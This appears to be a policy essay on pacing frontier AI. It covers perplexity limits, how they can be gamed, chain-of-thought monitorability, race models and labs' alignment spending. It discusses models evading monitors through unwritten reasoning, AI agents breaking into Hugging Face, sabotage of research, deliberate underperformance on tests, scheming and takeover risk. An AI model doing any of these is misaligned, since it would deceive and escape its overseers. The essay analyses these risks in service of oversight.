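A limit on AI capability works only if developers and auditors can tell when a model has reached it. OpenAI has called for common limits, which require a number that means the same thing at every company. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a developer takes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

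log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and that two models give the last three words these probabilities:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| "really" after "I" | 20% | 25% |
| "like" after "I really" | 50% | 60% |
| "chocolate" after "I really like" | 5% | 10% |
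| Log-perplexity | 1.77 | 1.40 |
| Perplexity | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of log-perplexity. The weaker model's perplexity is about 5.8, which means it is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 5.8 equally likely words. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it right after pretraining on text they kept out of the training data.

Pachocki supports the measure because he thinks pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and later methods mostly harness it. If so, a developer that tracks how well a model predicts is tracking the source of new abilities, including those nobody has thought to test.

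### OpenAI's scores and the proposed limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores with the essay. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 therefore assigned the correct token in OpenAI's test text a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 assigned it about 47%.

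Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability reaches about 50%. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki admits to not knowing what those abilities will be. The range is an extrapolation, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

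OpenAI could reach the expected range soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the company's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to the expected range would take roughly three years at the older rate, but five or six months at the newer one.

Developers could cross Pachocki's proposed limit once they reached an agreed milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's essay does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start.

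### Comparing scores between companies

Davidmanheim's objection is that companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token is easier to predict and the average loss is lower. Suppose that two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 105. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 155, their scores are

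105 / 130 ≈ 0.81 and 105 / 155 ≈ 0.68.

The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's range, although it is no better than the first. Dividing by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the passage's number of characters, fixes this. If the passage has 600 characters, both models score 0.175 per character. In reply to Davidmanheim's point, OpenAI staff correctly said that such an adjustment is not hard.

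Even OpenAI's scores may not be fully comparable with one another. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published scores may not correct for this.

The choice of test text is harder to agree on. OpenAI uses a small set of its own unpublished code, and Anthropic uses its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's recent models did better because their training included more code.

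*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) offers some evidence against that worry. Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. Whether this holds for OpenAI's models is unknown. A shared test set would settle the question, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could make one fairly easily. That body would have to keep the text secret, since a model trained on it could have memorized it.

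### Gains from later training

The main problem with perplexity is that it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and better test text would not solve this. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan replied to Pachocki on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers can also manipulate loss, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

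The figures that oaoage reports from Kaplan's reply set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, which was 12 points weaker. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would be about a year and a half of progress on Epoch AI's similar index, where the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also differed in score (130, 133 and 140) despite having nearly the same loss.

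Ivanov estimated how fast capability would still improve under a perplexity limit. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. It might not, because under a limit those companies would put far more effort into later training than the developers in Ivanov's data did.

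Halving the speed would still help a lot. In the earlier example of a 12-month gap with improving countermeasures, it lengthened the window from 16 months to 48. But Larsen and colleagues think later training alone could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter AI despite the limit.

Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning concerns safety as well as speed. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes a warning in the reply that reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". This method rewards models for high-scoring outputs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to raise a score. The figures support Anthropic's argument, though it is also convenient for the company, which has said it prefers tests of capability.

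### Gaming the number

A developer could also make a capable model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that could do almost any task but never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so if the test text contains a Z, its perplexity is infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite.

An auditor would notice an infinite score but might miss a smaller distortion. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.70, and the developer trains it to assign a probability of one in a million, instead of 50%, to a few tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each occurrence of those tokens adds about 13.1 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.13 to 0.83, and the model would seem to be well short of the limit.

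Auditors could catch this trick by checking which tokens contribute most to the loss. Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the training code and briefly train the model further to bring out any prediction skill the developer had hidden. But it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, which would worsen the model's perplexity as a side effect.

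A limit on finished models also risks an overhang of unused training methods, which rivals could steal. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because the extra time is valuable and companies could improve the rule later. They would favour it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The same doubt applies to Pachocki's milestone, whatever number is chosen for the limit. A successor to current monitors would count as a milestone only if people could show that it works on models more capable than the ones they tested it on.

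### Reasoning that models do not write down

Perplexity may be more useful as a warning about monitoring. Developers use other AI systems to check a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. A monitor can't check a model's reasoning if the model can solve the problem without writing anything.

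*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning could make models better at controlling what they write in the chain of thought, which would help a model that wanted to mislead its monitors. A perplexity limit that pushed companies towards reinforcement learning might therefore restrict models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, but make the chain of thought a less reliable guide to their reasoning.

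draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link in December. The analysis estimates that OpenAI's internal model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes without any visible reasoning, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes, according to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks this way by 2027.

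The estimate is rough, partly because outsiders cannot always switch off a model's reasoning. Holding perplexity constant would also not stop models from getting better at unwritten reasoning, because perplexity is not the only factor. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped" model, which runs its internal calculation through the same layers several times before producing a token. On one benchmark without written reasoning, its score was about 6.6 standard deviations above the one predicted from perplexity in earlier models.

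Losing the ability to monitor models could close the window even if the models became no better at causing harm. In the earlier example, monitors with a 10% chance of catching each harmful attempt missed all 30 attempts about 4% of the time. If that chance falls to 1%, they miss all 30 about 74% of the time. When lower perplexity makes a model both more capable and harder to monitor, the frontier moves up while the upper edge of the window moves down.

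The danger would probably reach alignment research early, because sabotaging research can take little thought. Hubinger's example of sabotage, flipping the sign of an experimental result, needs far less than 25 minutes of thought. By comparison, OpenAI's agents needed days of discussion to break into Hugging Face, which left a long written record.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. The decline may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that was informative about their output, without using a monitor that the models could learn to fool. Monitoring improved on all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.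 However, models trained this way can still do short tasks without written reasoning. Kaplan favours monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, which could help with those tasks if they prove reliable.

### Other yardsticks

Training compute is easier to verify than perplexity, and a developer knows it before training starts. But a fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient, a developer can stay within the cap and train a model that would once have needed three times the limit. Perplexity reflects those gains, which is why one METR researcher, speaking personally, thought it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Lifland and Stein-Perlman prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for research, which slows progress but does not measure how far it has gone.

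Capability tests measure the danger more directly than other measures do, but the result depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all centred on mathematics and programming. It found none in the fourth, which gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Tests also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, which is why Pachocki wanted a more general measure.

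Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would pay at least as much attention to the share of model-building work that AI does. This share gives a developer some warning that progress may accelerate, and it is relevant to when the window opens. It is weak evidence of when the window closes, since a model could do most of a company's research while the monitors watching it still worked well.

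| Yardstick | When a developer can know it | What it misses | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient methods | Simple limits on the size of training runs |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Later training and changes in design | Early warning that new abilities may appear |
| Capability tests | Once the model can do tasks | Abilities nobody tests | Finding specific dangerous skills |
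| Share of research done by AI | After months of use | How dangerous the models are | Tracking the lower edge and the speed of progress |
| Tasks done without written reasoning | Once the model can do tasks | Other kinds of monitoring | Finding out when monitors are failing |

Kaplan proposes measuring overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, which together cover both sides of the upper edge. To judge whether it is nearing the edge, a developer should give the most weight to tests of dangerous skills and of monitoring. If a model can do a harmful task from start to finish without written reasoning, and other monitors miss it when evaluators plant such tasks, the developer has good reason to stop. The developer can use perplexity to plan when to run those tests, but the right threshold depends on how ability without written reasoning rises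 as perplexity falls. OpenAI has published that relationship for its own models, and draganover wants every other frontier developer to do the same.

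## The record of developers' spending on alignment under competition

A well-measured limit on capability would give developers more time inside the window, but they would still have to decide how to use that time. A company can put the same AI agents to work on alignment or on its next product, and if it chooses alignment, a competitor may take its customers.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

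A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

s = µ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because skill then matters more to winning than taking risks does.

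If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up:

s = Δ / e,

again up to 1. A leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it.

With µ = 1, a team that drops all precautions gains as much speed as the largest possible difference in skill. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities of disaster:

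| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows its lead is small takes risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner of a race with more teams is more likely to be strong enough to be careful and still win.

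The last column roughly describes the leading American companies. They are rarely more than a few months apart, and each can see from public benchmarks where the others stand. But the model assumes that precautions only slow a team down, that the race has a single winner, and that no team can make a binding promise. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, all of which would change the race itself.

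### A two-company example

The same problem appears in a simpler example with invented numbers. Two companies can each give either 30% or 5% of their AI labour to alignment. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both give 30%, 75% if only one does, and 60% if neither does. Companies that spend the same share the market equally, but if one spends less on alignment, its better products win it 80% of the market. Each company's payoff is its market share multiplied by the chance that there is no catastrophe:

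| | B gives 30% | B gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives 30%** | A 45, B 45 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A gives 5%** | A 60, B 15 | A 30, B 30 |

Both companies prefer 45 each to 30 each. But each earns more by giving 5% whatever the other does, so they end up with 30 each.

Small changes to the example can remove the temptation. If the less careful company won only 55% of the market, it would get about 41, so it would do better to stay careful. A fine of more than 15 would have the same effect. A company would also give 30%, whatever its rival did, if it valued avoiding a catastrophe, apart from its own earnings, at more than the value of the entire market.

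Repetition can also help. A company that stops cooperating gains 15 once, but if its rival then does the same, it loses 15 in every later round. This works only if each company can see what the other spends and takeoff is slow enough to allow later rounds.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to this and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Kahn relied on about six anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety.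 Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% at first and most of it in the last year. Under the last option, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claimed to be on schedule.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity was equivalent to about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 capacity. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger, but a fixed amount would still become a smaller share of the company's capacity as it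 grew.

Internal politics may have mattered as much as competition. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, along with the co-founder John Schulman.

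Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasised testing the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. That view is defensible, but it favours work that a company needs for its next release anyway. Even with little computing power, the Superalignment team had published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic's AI agents worked on in 2026.

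### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0 removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently doubted that any company could slow down alone without regulation.

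In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- Capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was either high or low, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available.
- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
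- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor. It also promises to delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a less careful rival, which is when the race model predicts the least caution. The first promise resembles the model's formula for the leader, because Anthropic is willing to wait only while it keeps its lead.

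Anthropic's reasoning is sound if the numbers resemble those in the two-company example, where a company that is careful alone gets 15 instead of 30. But Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard this as a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust any company's safety promises.

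In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes risk reports, including one in August, and a list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met at least one of these goals early. In October, almost three months ahead of the target, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system helps protect against misuse but does little for alignment.

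### What companies disclose about their spending

The best public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that safety work had used about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The figures do not show how much of the AI-driven work was for safety, which matters most for automated alignment research.

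A single week may not be typical, and "safety" may include more than alignment. But IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of the company's effort that goes to safety could be well above 6%.

A 6% share is close to the 5% that Ryan Greenblatt's hypothetical company spent. That 5% was enough only if each unit of capability research required very little safety research.

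Even a small share of a developer's spending can be a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research and development, 6% of that half would be about $300 million, enough to pay for more than 16,000 experiments like the $18,000 one on weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic probably has enough money to work on problems that people have already turned into pipelines. It is more likely to be short of well-designed problems and of computing power for experiments on its largest models.

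OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects OpenAI will sometimes have to solve serious alignment problems with governments and other developers "before proceeding further", but gives no budget for solving them. None of the three companies regularly publishes a count of its safety staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of them is spending more on alignment as its AI improves, or compare the companies' spending.

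### Protests against Anthropic

On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and how the heads of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. A resignation like this removes a worried employee from the company. It is evidence that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but weaker evidence about alignment budgets.

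The broadest protest came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement's signatories include AI safety researchers, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

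These groups probably signed for different reasons. The statement says Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can object to, while the Center for AI Safety separately says the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories' agreement shows widespread distrust of Anthropic, but they may not support the same remedy.

Anthropic's stock market filing supports part of the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also states in the filing that pacing has to happen across the industry. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would really pay for safety, because the filing is meant to reassure investors.

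The company's answer to the charge about its pledges is the one it gave in February, that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November, and that the share sale still raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and its training delay less than two weeks after the statement, but it had been arguing for a slowdown since September, so the protest may have had little to do with either decision.

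### Reasons to expect more spending

Some safety work also makes products better, though the race model treats it purely as a cost. Customers do not want a model that flatters them, invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and all three were among the ten failures in Anthropic's August experiment. A company that lets AI agents work on its own code also has an immediate interest in knowing that they won't break into other companies. In the two-company example, such work would reduce the market share that the careless company wins.

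Commercial incentives are much weaker for problems that customers can't see. A model that schemes competently would behave well in every product test. Research on whether alignment methods will work for far more capable models also earns nothing today, but it is the research developers most need to finish before they leave the window.

Companies copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require something similar. Now that Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment, other companies could also follow it in weakening theirs.

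Developers have also accepted some delays. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. These delays are real concessions, since both companies have billions of dollars of hardware to keep in use. But they were too short for either company to lose its competitive position, and OpenAI's followed an attack it could not ignore.

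### Requiring companies to reallocate computing power

If competition keeps spending on alignment low, a rule that binds every company could help all of them. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US government set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between customers and research in 2025, so its capability research might have to shrink to around a tenth of its former share. Companies would keep their revenue, which makes the rule easier to accept than a complete pause.

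The obvious way to cheat is to call capability research "safety". Much research is a mixture of the two, and a company knows far more about its own research than any regulator does. To address this, the project would make companies publish the code and results of all work funded by the safety share, an idea inspired by a suggestion from Evan Hubinger. A company could still use that share for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the benefits.

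If safety research is published, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments so that they don't leak. People would then learn less from the research about the models that matter. The project would let auditors approve some redactions. It would first require companies to spend at least about 5% of their total computing power on safety, then raise that minimum. Even 5% could be an increase for Anthropic, because if research takes half of its computing power, the 6% of research computing power it spends on safety is only about 3% of the total.

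The customer share has its own loopholes. A developer could sell computing power to another company, have that company generate training data with it, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The project would ban both practices and give auditors extensive access to each company to check for them. If the government adjusted the shares according to how capable models were, developers might train models to do badly on its tests. To look for this, auditors could train the models further on the tested tasks and have AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

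In November Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a simpler version. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would limit capability research. Their example shows how the same company might look before and after:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
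| Running safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The change raises the company's ratio of other research to capability research from one-sixteenth, about what Anthropic's 6% implies, to more than one-half. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

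Disclosure would be useful even without a cap, because companies could see whether their rivals were keeping a promise to be careful. In the race model, the danger from information comes from knowing rivals' capabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to information about their precautions. But a company might race harder if it learned from the figures that a rival was about to catch up.

Auditors would need a definition of capability research that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, though they would ignore activities that use little computing power. In a longer version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic record-keeping would not withstand determined cheating,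 but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using about 21% for capability research.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can move computing power to safety research from customers as well as from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the main version of the model, doing this early in takeoff reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule that also cuts capability research reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point.

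Those results depend on how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. Gan's finding about timing is more useful to policymakers now: committing to a fixed share for safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless that research also speeds up capability. Much alignment research does make models more useful, which gives companies a reason to fund it and regulators a reason to monitor its other effects.
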